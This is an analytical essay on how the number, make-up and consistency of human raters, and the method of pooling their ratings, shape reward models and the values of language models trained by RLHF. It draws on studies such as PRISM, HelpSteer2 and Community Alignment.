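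Estimating self-agreement for a whole pool of raters takes fairly few repeated judgments. If a developer uses 1,000 of a budget of 30,000 judgments to repeat items, the standard error will be a little over one percentage point. Estimating it for each individual takes far more, since 20 repeats per person leave a standard error of about nine points.

Survey researchers have known for decades that people can answer the same question differently at different times. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers on several political issues were only weakly related to their later answers to the same questions. Many seemed to answer without having an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some of the ratings used to train AI models also come from people with no real opinion on what they are rating,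 and that developers should check for such ratings before deciding how to combine people's preferences.

Researchers looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, whose participants scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. In 683 pairs of ratings, the same person had rated answers to very similar prompts, and in 136 of those pairs (20%) the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. One annotator scored an accurate explanation of the rules for burying a geocache (a container that hobbyists hide for others to find) at 89 one time and 15 another. Another annotator scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.

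Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by likely cause:

| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | The greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

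These cases show what unstable ratings look like but not how common they are, because the researchers chose only cases with a gap of 15 points or more. They also sorted the cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, so greetings were almost certain to end up in the first row. Some of the swings may instead have come from the other answers shown, since PRISM participants scored several side by side and the same greeting may look better next to a poor answer. Only four of the 44 cases involved moral or political values, so this is weak evidence about the judgments that matter most here.

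In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts asked for essentially the same thing in different words, and in 17% of cases the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to an equivalent request that used other technical terms. The average rating also differed by 15 points between these two wordings, so part of the inconsistency was a bias that raters shared.

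In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. They take this as a sign that unstable judgments distort the pooled result.

It could equally be a reason to doubt the filter. A rater who scores every prompt at 100 is perfectly consistent, while one who sees degrees of harm has more room to be inconsistent. Dropping inconsistent raters may therefore remove people with a more permissive view of harm as well as people who have no view. Raters' backgrounds would do little to help the developer tell the two groups apart, since demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering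 produces a better reward model.

A gentler approach is to filter out raters' inconsistency without removing the raters. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), Gordon, Zhou and colleagues estimated how consistent each annotator was, separated stable opinions from noise, and compared a classifier's predictions with each person's stable opinion instead of the majority label. They found that standard tests had overstated classifiers' performance on subjective tasks because those tests ignored people who consistently disagreed with the majority.

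The same idea gives a rough estimate of how much dissent reflects real disagreement. Suppose 30% of labels on an item go against the majority. If each label has a 10% chance of departing from the rater's stable opinion, then about 25% of raters really disagree. If the chance is 30%, noise accounts for all the dissent, and the developer can safely use the majority's answer. Assuming that all dissenters are wrong, or that they all hold a different moral view, would give the wrong result in one of these cases.

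### What raters disagree about

Asking raters to judge the same item again cannot separate different values from different readings of the task. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be just as consistent as one who always takes it to mean "comforting". To tell the two causes apart, the developer has to look at what raters disagree about.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, did this for two public datasets in which several people had compared the same answers. They counted raters as diverging if they disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out cases where everyone had at most a slight preference. Raters diverged on 39% of the comparisons in MultiPref and 24% of the 12,000 in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these cases and identified ten causes of disagreement in four classes, often finding several in one case.

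| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
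| Refusals | Which kind of refusal is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements and broken output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that over 75% of disagreements between raters involve individual preferences or unclear prompts, so treating disagreement as simple noise is a mistake. For example, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Another user told the model to pretend to be a database server. One answer described what such a server does, while the other displayed a command prompt, and both are fair readings of the request.

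That counts against removing raters merely because they dissent, but it doesn't show that removing them usually excludes a moral view. Most of the disagreements were about length, layout and taste. If a developer removes the raters who prefer short answers, the model becomes wordier, but no moral view is excluded. The researchers also inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts. Nobody asked the raters the same question again, so some who preferred the long answer about necklaces might have preferred the short one a week later.

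Labelling hate speech comes closer to a moral judgment. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) study HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 online posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. In 43% of the disagreements in the test set, they were split only between hateful and offensive.

The crowdworkers also highlighted the words that led to their decision, so their disagreements can be checked for carelessness. If disagreement came from misreading, people who chose different labels should have highlighted different words. In 58% of these pairs, at least half of the words highlighted by either person were highlighted by both. The average overlap was no lower than for pairs who chose the same label. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed. These raters had evidently read the post, and they drew the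 line between offence and hatred in different places. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the line depends on a person's culture or on their individual understanding of the word "hateful".

Some disagreement exists only because the rating form forces a choice. A Malaysian who has to pick the better answer to "When did Malaysia become independent?" must choose between 1957, when Malaya left British rule, and 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, let 20 Malaysians accept or reject each of three answers separately. For 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by at least two of the three people who judged them, so picking a single winner would have discarded at least one answer that most of them accepted.

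Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had approved the same share at random, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more approved answers, so the 79% is little evidence of Malaysia's cultural variety in particular. It does show that people often find several answers acceptable, and a developer who asks only "which is better?" will record some of that tolerance as conflict.

### A mild majority against a strong minority

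If a real difference in values remains after all this checking, pooling still has to turn it into a single score. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A by 0.5 points and 40% prefer answer B by 3 points. Averaging the strengths of these preferences puts B ahead by 0.9 points, but counting raters puts A ahead.

Which answer the reward model scores higher depends on how consistently raters pick the one they prefer. If they always do, A gets 60% of the labels and scores 0.41 points higher than B, no matter how strongly the minority prefers B. If raters choose according to the logistic formula on which the reward model is based, the mild group picks A only 62% of the time, while the strong group picks B 95% of the time. A's share of the labels falls to 39%, and B scores 0.44 points higher.

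| How raters choose | Labels for A | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic formula, $\beta=1$ | 39% | B, by 0.44 |
| Logistic formula, $\beta=10$ | 60% | A, by 0.39 |
| Always the preferred answer | 60% | A, by 0.41 |

$\beta$ is the rater's consistency, as in the discussion of weighting. If a developer replaced ordinary raters with more consistent people who held the same values in the same proportions, the winning answer would change from B to A. Selecting for consistency can therefore stop a minority's strong preferences from deciding the result, even when the minority's share of the raters stays the same.

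Whether B should win is debatable. Democracies usually count votes without measuring how much people care, partly because anyone can claim to care a great deal. Ordinary preference learning also ignores how much raters care, but only as a side effect of the method, and a developer should make that choice knowingly.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) studies ratings that depend on hidden context, meaning something the reward model doesn't see, such as who the rater is. It shows that when there are more than two such answers to rank, standard preference learning unintentionally ranks them by their Borda count. Conitzer and colleagues mentioned this connection between preference learning and the Borda count.

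Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of labels that prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$, and suppose the developer compares every pair equally often. Write $\sigma$ for the logistic function and $r_a$ for the score of $a$. Fitting stops improving when, for every answer $a$,

$$\sum_b \sigma(r_a-r_b)=\sum_b p(a,b)$$

We can let $b$ run over all the answers, including $a$ itself, since that adds one half to each side. The left side is then the same increasing function of the score for every answer, so the answer with the largest right side has the highest score. The right side adds up how often an answer beats each of the others, which is its Borda count.

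If answers C and D are added to the example, the 60% rank the four as A, B, C, D, and the 40% rank them B, C, D, A. Everyone always chooses according to their ranking. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its win rates add up to 1.8. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C and D, so its win rates add up to 2.4. B now gets the highest score, although 60% still prefer A to B and nobody's choices are noisy.

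The extra answers provide a crude measure of preference strength, because the minority ranks A two places further below B than it would if those were the only two answers. If everyone had disliked C and D, both groups would have ranked them last and A would have stayed ahead. The rule doesn't hold exactly when some pairs appear more often than others.

The fitted scores also don't show how divided the raters were. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined labels and measured the difference it predicted between two answers on the dataset's five-point scale. The average difference was 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. It was 1.34 when raters strongly preferred opposite answers, which is closer to the average for an agreed winner than for an agreed tie. Training on every rater's label instead of the combined one made the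 predicted differences smaller overall, but the model still did not separate disputed comparisons from agreed ones.

A single score can't solve this, however it is fitted. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues make the general point in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), and a small example shows why it holds. If 80% of raters belong to a group that picks A nine times out of ten, and the other 20% to a group that picks it twice in ten, the pooled reward model predicts A with probability 0.76. That is off by 0.14 for the majority and by 0.56 for the minority. Moving the prediction closer to one group's rate moves it further from the other's, and any single prediction is off by at least 0.35 for one of them. More labels from the same population make the 0.76 more precise but don't reduce either error.

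### Rewards that keep the disagreement

One remedy, proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, is to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. The range is narrow and centered on a middling score if everyone finds the answer mediocre, and wide if half the raters love it and half hate it. Zhang and colleagues tested a version that learns from every rater's label. It distinguished disputed comparisons from agreed ones better than a standard reward model did, scoring 0.16 higher on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

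A developer could have the chatbot ask what the user wants or present more than one view when the range is wide. But careless raters widen the range just as a moral dispute does, so the developer would still need repeated ratings to tell the two apart.

Chakraborty and colleagues take another route and learn separate rewards for separate groups. They then train the model to do as well as possible for whichever group fares worst:

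$$\max_\pi\; \min_g\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r_g(x,y)\right]$$

Here $r_g$ is the reward learned from group $g$ and $\pi$ is the model in training. Suppose the majority scores answer A at 3, B at 0 and a compromise C at 2, while the minority scores A at 0, B at 3 and C at 2. If the majority makes up 80% of the pool, A has the highest average score, at 2.4 compared with 2.0 for C. The new rule selects C because its lowest score from either group is 2, compared with 0 for A and B.

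This rule protects minorities, but it relies on comparing scores across groups, and raters' comparisons determine only the differences between scores within a group. Adding 10 to all of the minority's scores would not change any predicted choice, but the majority would then always be the worst-off group, and the rule would pick A. The developer must decide how to put the groups on a common scale, because the labels don't determine it. The rule also protects a group with 1% of the raters as much as one with 40%, regardless of what that group wants.

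A developer can also model annotators individually and choose among them later. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Lam and colleagues train a model to predict each annotator's judgment. The user then specifies the make-up of a jury, for instance six women and six men, and the system combines the predicted judgments of annotators who fit. This makes the mix of views an explicit setting that people can debate, rather than a result of who signed up to label. However, the system can only draw on annotators in the pool, so if the pool is 40 similar contractors, any jury will be made up of similar people.

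The way a system combines individual annotators' judgments also matters. Muhumuza and colleagues built a classifier with a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged the outputs. On posts where the annotators agreed, it was right 83% of the time, slightly more often than a classifier trained on majority labels. On disputed posts, it was right 55% of the time, compared with 58% for the majority-label classifier. The researchers see this as evidence that developers must change how they collect labels, because no later correction recovers what the majority vote discards.

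The evidence for that is weak. The test apparently counted one label per post as correct, so a classifier got no credit for predicting the minority's label. Averaging also merges the judgments that the separate outputs had kept apart. When the classifier got borderline posts wrong, its average confidence was 50% instead of 71%, and on contested questions that lower confidence may be worth a small loss in accuracy.

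### A test with 1,095 raters

Most of these arguments concern reward models or classifiers. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested whether the choice of raters and the method of combining their ratings change how a finished language model behaves. They recruited 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. On average, 3.1 people judged each of 1,761 answers, and they disagreed at least slightly in 85% of cases.

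Groups rated answers differently, as they had in DICES and D3CODE. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of calling an answer more emotionally aware, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals. People within the same group also disagreed. Agreement on toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement, so a few people from a group represent the rest of it poorly.

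Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven open language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from one group at a time. Each comparison used the same number of ratings per group, so the amount of data can't explain the differences. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.4 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those trained on Black participants'.

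This is direct evidence that the makeup of the rater pool affects the model, which surveys of existing chatbots could not provide. It doesn't show that one group's ratings produce a better model, because another AI, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers, and its scores for emotional awareness may match some groups' views more closely than others'. Ali and colleagues compared its scores with those of two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement, but this doesn't establish which group's view of emotional awareness is right.

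They also compared five ways of handling disagreement about toxicity. The table shows the average change in toxicity, scored from 0 to 1, after fine-tuning. The label counts follow from the size of the dataset.

| Ratings used for training | Labels available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average rating of each answer | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
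| One rater's label for each answer | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | about 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did. The difference of 0.084 is larger than any difference between groups, so in this study how the ratings were combined mattered more than who gave them. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a safety signal that majority voting suppresses.

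The comparison is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems, because keeping every rating supplies about three times as many labels as majority vote, and Ali and colleagues describe no attempt to equalise the amount of training data in this comparison. The poor result for unanimous answers could also be due to their small number, about 260.

The row for averages helps separate the two explanations. Averaging also leaves one label per answer, yet it reduced toxicity 45% more than majority vote and almost as much as keeping every rating. So a shortage of labels probably isn't the main reason majority vote did badly. With about three raters and a five-point scale, majority vote often has to break a tie at random. If three people answer "disagree", "neutral" and "strongly agree", it picks one of those answers, while the average takes account of all three. Majority vote did little better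 than using a single rater.

But averaging merges everyone's answers into one number, which hides their disagreement, and it is the standard way to cancel noise. Its success is at least as consistent with much of the disagreement being noise as with minorities seeing dangers that others missed. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have needed to ask some participants the same question twice.

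Lower toxicity is also different from wider moral coverage. A model can learn never to insult women and still give everyone the same advice about who should look after an ageing parent. It may even become less toxic by applying the strictest group's standard to all users. To measure coverage, researchers would need to ask the trained models contested moral questions and check which of the raters' views the models could still express.

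## How many raters does it take to cover a population's moral views?

A model can't learn a moral view from its raters if none of them holds it, however the developer combines their ratings. Whether a small pool includes a given view is partly a matter of luck. If a share $p$ of the population holds the view and the developer draws $n$ raters at random, the chance that all of them lack it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

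If 5% of people believe it is always wrong to move an ageing parent into a care home, a random pool of 40 raters has a 13% chance of including none of them. For a view that 1% of people hold, the chance is 67%.

Solving for $n$ gives the pool size needed for a 95% chance of at least one holder:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

That comes to 59 raters for a view with a 5% share, 299 for 1%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%.

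Developers still use pools much smaller than this. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes reward models whose human labels came from fewer than 20 trained annotators, working over roughly nine months. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the number of raters behind three public datasets: HH-RLHF, PRISM and their own Community Alignment. The table shows how likely each pool would be to miss a view if it were a random draw from the population:

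| Pool | Raters | View held by 5% | View held by 1% | View held by 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | at most 19 | at least 38% | at least 83% | at least 98% |
| InstructGPT | about 40 | 13% | 67% | 96% |
| HH-RLHF | 115 | 0.3% | 31% | 89% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 22% |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 3% |

These figures are for one view at a time, and a developer will want to cover many. If 20 different views each have a 5% share, a random pool of 59 raters will miss about one of them on average. To have a 95% chance of including all 20, the developer needs about 117 raters.

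### Population size and random drawing

The size of the population hardly affects the chance of missing a view. Suppose 1% of people hold a view and the developer draws 299 raters at random. The chance that none of them holds it is 4.7% in a town of 10,000 and 5.0% in a country of 300 million. Population size matters much only when the raters make up a large share of the population.

A community's share of the population does matter, though, and it shrinks when the developer serves more people. A religious community of 8 million makes up 10% of a country of 80 million, so 29 randomly chosen raters are enough for a 95% chance of including a member. The same community is about 0.1% of the world's population, so the same chance requires about 3,000 raters. A chatbot with users worldwide therefore needs more raters than a national chatbot to cover the same communities.

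The formula also assumes that everyone is equally likely to end up in the pool. If 5% of the population holds a view but only 1% of the people who sign up for rating work do, the formula should use 1%. If nobody who holds the view signs up, adding more raters won't cover it.

InstructGPT's raters show how far a real pool can be from a random sample. None of the 19 who answered OpenAI's survey was 65 or older. If a fifth of the people OpenAI could have drawn had been that age, a random group of 19 would have had only about a 1% chance of including none of them. More likely, few people that age do this work or answered the survey, so hiring another 400 people the same way would probably not have fixed the gap.

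### One holder has little influence

A view held by only one rater gets very little weight. InstructGPT had only about eight moral prompts per contractor, so a lone dissenter might never see a question about ageing parents. Even if they do, pooling the ratings will usually favour the majority's answer.

People in the same group disagree, so a developer who wants to learn what the group thinks also needs to ask more than one member. To have a 95% chance of including at least five people who hold a particular view, the developer has to draw 181 people at random if 5% of the population holds it and 913 if 1% does.

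Widening the pool can even make a reward model worse. *PrefMoE* (2026) reports a test on simulated control tasks in which the number of annotators rose from 10 to 100 while the total number of comparisons stayed the same. Several standard reward models performed worse as the annotators' preferences diverged. The paper's proposed reward model, which sends different patterns of preference to different parts of the model, maintained its performance. Control tasks are very different from moral questions, but the result suggests that a developer who recruits more varied raters may also need a reward model that can represent their preferences separately.

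### PRISM's experiment with small samples

Several of the studies described earlier reused ratings from PRISM. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced PRISM, also includes the most direct experiment on how many people should choose a model for everyone else.

Researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries, through an online platform in late 2023. Of these, 1,396 talked with chatbots about subjects they chose, and the researchers encouraged them to discuss their values and topics that people around them disagree about. At the start of each conversation, up to four of 21 language models replied. Participants scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without guidelines on what makes a good answer.

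For the experiment, Kirk and colleagues used their American and British participants, whom they had recruited to match each country's census on age, gender and ethnicity. They drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random and found the model with the highest average rating in that sample. They then assumed everyone had to use this model and calculated how highly the whole national sample had rated it. They repeated the draw many times to see how often each sample size led to a poor choice.

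Smaller samples more often chose a model that the population rated lower. For any target rating, a larger sample appeared at least as likely as a smaller one to choose a model that reached it.

The researchers also drew samples of 100 from only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over. Samples from one group tended to leave people outside it worse off. In the American data, samples of men chose worse models for the whole population than samples drawn from everyone.

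Samples of only white Americans did better on the average rating across the whole population than samples of the same size drawn from everyone, but they left non-white participants worse off. A developer who looked only at the average would have judged the all-white samples better.

Choosing raters well can improve the choice of a single model, but no sample of raters could have found one that suited everybody. When participants saw the most popular model alongside up to three others, they gave it the top rating at most 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% that four equally popular models would each get, but most participants would still sometimes have preferred another model.

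Small samples have two disadvantages that the experiment doesn't separate: ten people may lack some of the population's views, and they also provide less data. In a related analysis, ten participants had rated about 200 replies, compared with about 2,000 for 100 participants, and each model had ratings from only about six of the ten. Ten full-time raters could supply 2,000 ratings, which would remove much of the noise but not the raters' individual deviations from the population's views.

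Even 100 people may be too few for this purpose. In the same analysis, rankings based on random samples of 100 did little to separate the ten best models.

Kirk and colleagues also point out that groups talk about different subjects, so a sample may choose a model because it handles that group's favourite topics well, even if everyone would judge the same answer alike. The census-matched samples are also too small to be reliably representative on traits the researchers did not measure, which may include moral views.

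The largest limitation is that the participants chose among finished models, and nobody trained a model on their ratings. The researchers write that an ideal experiment would have trained one, but that this was beyond the scope of their paper.

### Training on a lopsided pool

Later experiments have trained models on feedback from different groups. Ali and colleagues used ratings from real people to compare groups rather than pool sizes. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) varied both the mix and the number of simulated users, whose answers followed American opinion surveys.

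In one experiment, two copies of the same model learned from different audiences, one with 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans and the other with the reverse. Afterwards, the copies gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of 160 new questions that divide the parties, depending on the model family. Some of these differences may be random variation between training runs, but in all five runs for each family, the copies differed on average in the expected political direction.

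In a further test on a small model, Törnberg and colleagues increased the number of users per question from 10 to 50, keeping the questions and the lopsided mix of users the same. The share of questions on which the two copies differed rose from 21% to 33%. When both copies learned from the whole survey population instead, the share was only 4%.

The researchers ran each version of this test only once, and versions with more users also had more feedback, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the direction of the effect matches what the earlier error formula predicts if a skewed source acts like a shared bias.

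### More raters or more items

A developer with a fixed budget also has to decide how many people should judge each item. In *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied this choice for tests that compare two finished models. The "forest" is many items with few raters each, and the "tree" is few items with many raters each.

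Researchers fitted a simulation to existing ratings, including those in DICES and D3CODE, and created two artificial models, one deliberately worse than the other. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to detect the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, and the best way to divide those ratings among items.

The answer depended on what the test measured. One measure was accuracy, the share of items on which a model gives the label that most raters gave. Another was total variation, which compares the whole spread of answers:

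$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_c \left|h(c)-m(c)\right|$$

Here $h(c)$ is the share of people who choose label $c$ and $m(c)$ is the share the model predicts. If people split 70:30 on whether a comment is toxic and the model predicts 90:10, the total variation is 0.2. Accuracy would score this prediction as correct because the majority label is the same.

The table gives the best split of the smallest successful budget. The number of items is the budget divided by the number of raters per item.

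| Ratings simulated | For the majority label | For the spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 1 rater on each of 2,500 items | 120 raters on each of about 8 |
| DICES (safety of chatbot conversations) | 1 on each of 1,000 | 80 on each of about 6 |
| D3CODE (offensiveness of sentences) | 2 on each of 1,250 | 140 on each of about 7 |
| Job-related tweets, point of view | 1 on each of 250 | 40 on each of about 6 |
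| Job-related tweets, job changes | 100 on each of 5 | 240 on about 1 |

Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. They also stress that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if the developer divides them well.

The very large numbers in the last column call for some caution, because a test with 140 raters and seven items would show how people divide on those seven items but could leave out care homes, religion and most other contested subjects. The numbers also depend on the statistical goal. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval for total variation at the same budgets, the best number of raters per item was between one and eight. They have not checked the simulation's recommendations by collecting new ratings.

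Raters carry their habits from one item to the next, and a later simulation suggests that accounting for this by tracking individual raters raises the number needed. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that doing so increased the best number of raters per item in DICES from 40 to 100 on one measure of error.

All this work concerns evaluation. In training, a reward model can combine single judgments on many similar items, so one rater per item may be more useful than it is in a test. Developers must still choose between capturing the majority label and capturing the spread of opinion. A developer who wants only the majority's answer can reasonably spend the budget on more items, while one who wants to know how people divide on care homes has to ask many people the same question. The pool must then include at least as many raters as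 that question needs, so a team of 40 cannot supply 100 independent opinions on it.

### Views missing from the answers

Raters can express a view only if one of the answers they are shown reflects it. Suppose all four answers about the ageing parent start from the parent's right to decide. A rater who believes that children have a religious duty to look after parents at home can pick only the least bad one. Hiring a thousand more raters who share that belief would not add an answer that reflects it.

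Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, tested how common this problem is. They surveyed about 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing, and chose among four answers. The researchers had selected three to differ in values, one at each end of a scale and one in the middle. The fourth was an ordinary answer from a Llama model.

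The analysis used two scales that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

People in every country varied widely on both scales, but the 21 language models the researchers tested did not. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values, a range that matched only 41% of people's preferences.

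Developers usually produce the answers that raters choose between by running a model several times with some randomness. When Zhang and colleagues did this, a set of four answers included at least one with traditional values only 15% of the time and at least one with survival values 30% of the time. More randomness did not consistently help, because it changed the words more than the values.

The researchers got better results by prompting one model to write four answers together and to make them represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the figures to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values.

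On a single prompt, the variety of candidate answers can matter more than the number of raters. Suppose 5% of people hold a view that appears among the candidates as often as traditional values did. If 40 random raters all judge the same prompt with the more varied answers, there is about a 52% chance that at least one of them holds the view and can choose an answer that expresses it. With the ordinary answers, that chance can't exceed 15%, however many raters there are.

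The researchers then tested whether models could learn these values from the different sets of candidates. For prompts from PRISM, they had an AI judge choose the answer that better fitted a particular value. Fine-tuning on ordinary candidates barely changed the models, even when the candidates came from 21 models. With the more varied candidates, the fine-tuned models beat the originals in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons on the chosen value.

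In these training tests, the same AI judge labelled the data and scored the results, and no human rater took part. On a small hand-labelled set, the judge agreed with people 86% of the time on the first scale and 78% on the second. The tests are good evidence that candidate answers limit what a model can learn, but they don't show how well a model would learn from a real pool of raters with mixed views.

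Zhang and colleagues used the varied candidates to collect Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how raters' opinions divide. For 44% of comparisons, raters also explained their choice, which gave them some chance to describe an answer missing from the candidates.

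### Choosing a small pool by lot

Citizens' assemblies face the same problem as a developer with room for only 40 raters, because a few dozen people must represent a whole country. Organisers typically invite people at random, then draw members by lot from those who accept. The draw typically uses stratified selection, which gives each group a fixed number of places so that the assembly matches the population on traits such as age, gender and education.

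Stratification helps most when a view is concentrated in a group that the developer can identify. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population, half its members hold a certain view, and nobody else does. A random pool of 40 raters has a 13% chance of missing the view. Reserving four places for the group lowers this to 6%, and reserving eight lowers it to 0.4%. The developer can then give each of the eight raters' labels a weight of 0.5 and everyone else's a weight of 1.125, which keeps the group's influence on the pooled result at 10%. The unequal weights reduce the effective size of the pool only slightly, from 40 to about 38.

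If the same view is spread evenly over all the groups, quotas don't help and the chance of missing it stays at 13%.

Developers can't solve this by adding more quotas to a small pool. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to rate 28 models, and sampled them in 22 groups, each defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation within one country. Including just one person for every combination of the three traits would take 36 people in the United States and 60 in Britain. A pool of 40 can match the overall share of each category, but not of every combination.

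A more direct method is to stratify by moral views themselves. A developer could give a short moral questionnaire to 1,000 randomly invited people, who would almost certainly include some holders of any view shared by 1% of the population. The developer could then choose 40 of them so that each important answer has at least two supporters. One person can hold minority views on several questions, so 40 people can cover far more than 20 views, even with two supporters for each. The questionnaire will miss views it doesn't ask about, so it makes sense to fill some of the 40 places at random.

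People can also refuse the invitation, and if those with strong religious objections to AI refuse more often, the pool will under-represent them even if the original list was random. Fair pay and flexible hours may persuade people who would refuse for practical reasons, but probably not those who would refuse on principle.

The developer could replace the 40 raters with a new random 40 every month. Over eight months this would bring in 320 people, and the chance of never including someone with a view held by 1% of the population would fall from 67% to 4%. The team would stay small enough for the developer to talk to everyone in it. However, the developer would have to train eight groups instead of one, and each rater who held the view would still supply only a small part of the labels.
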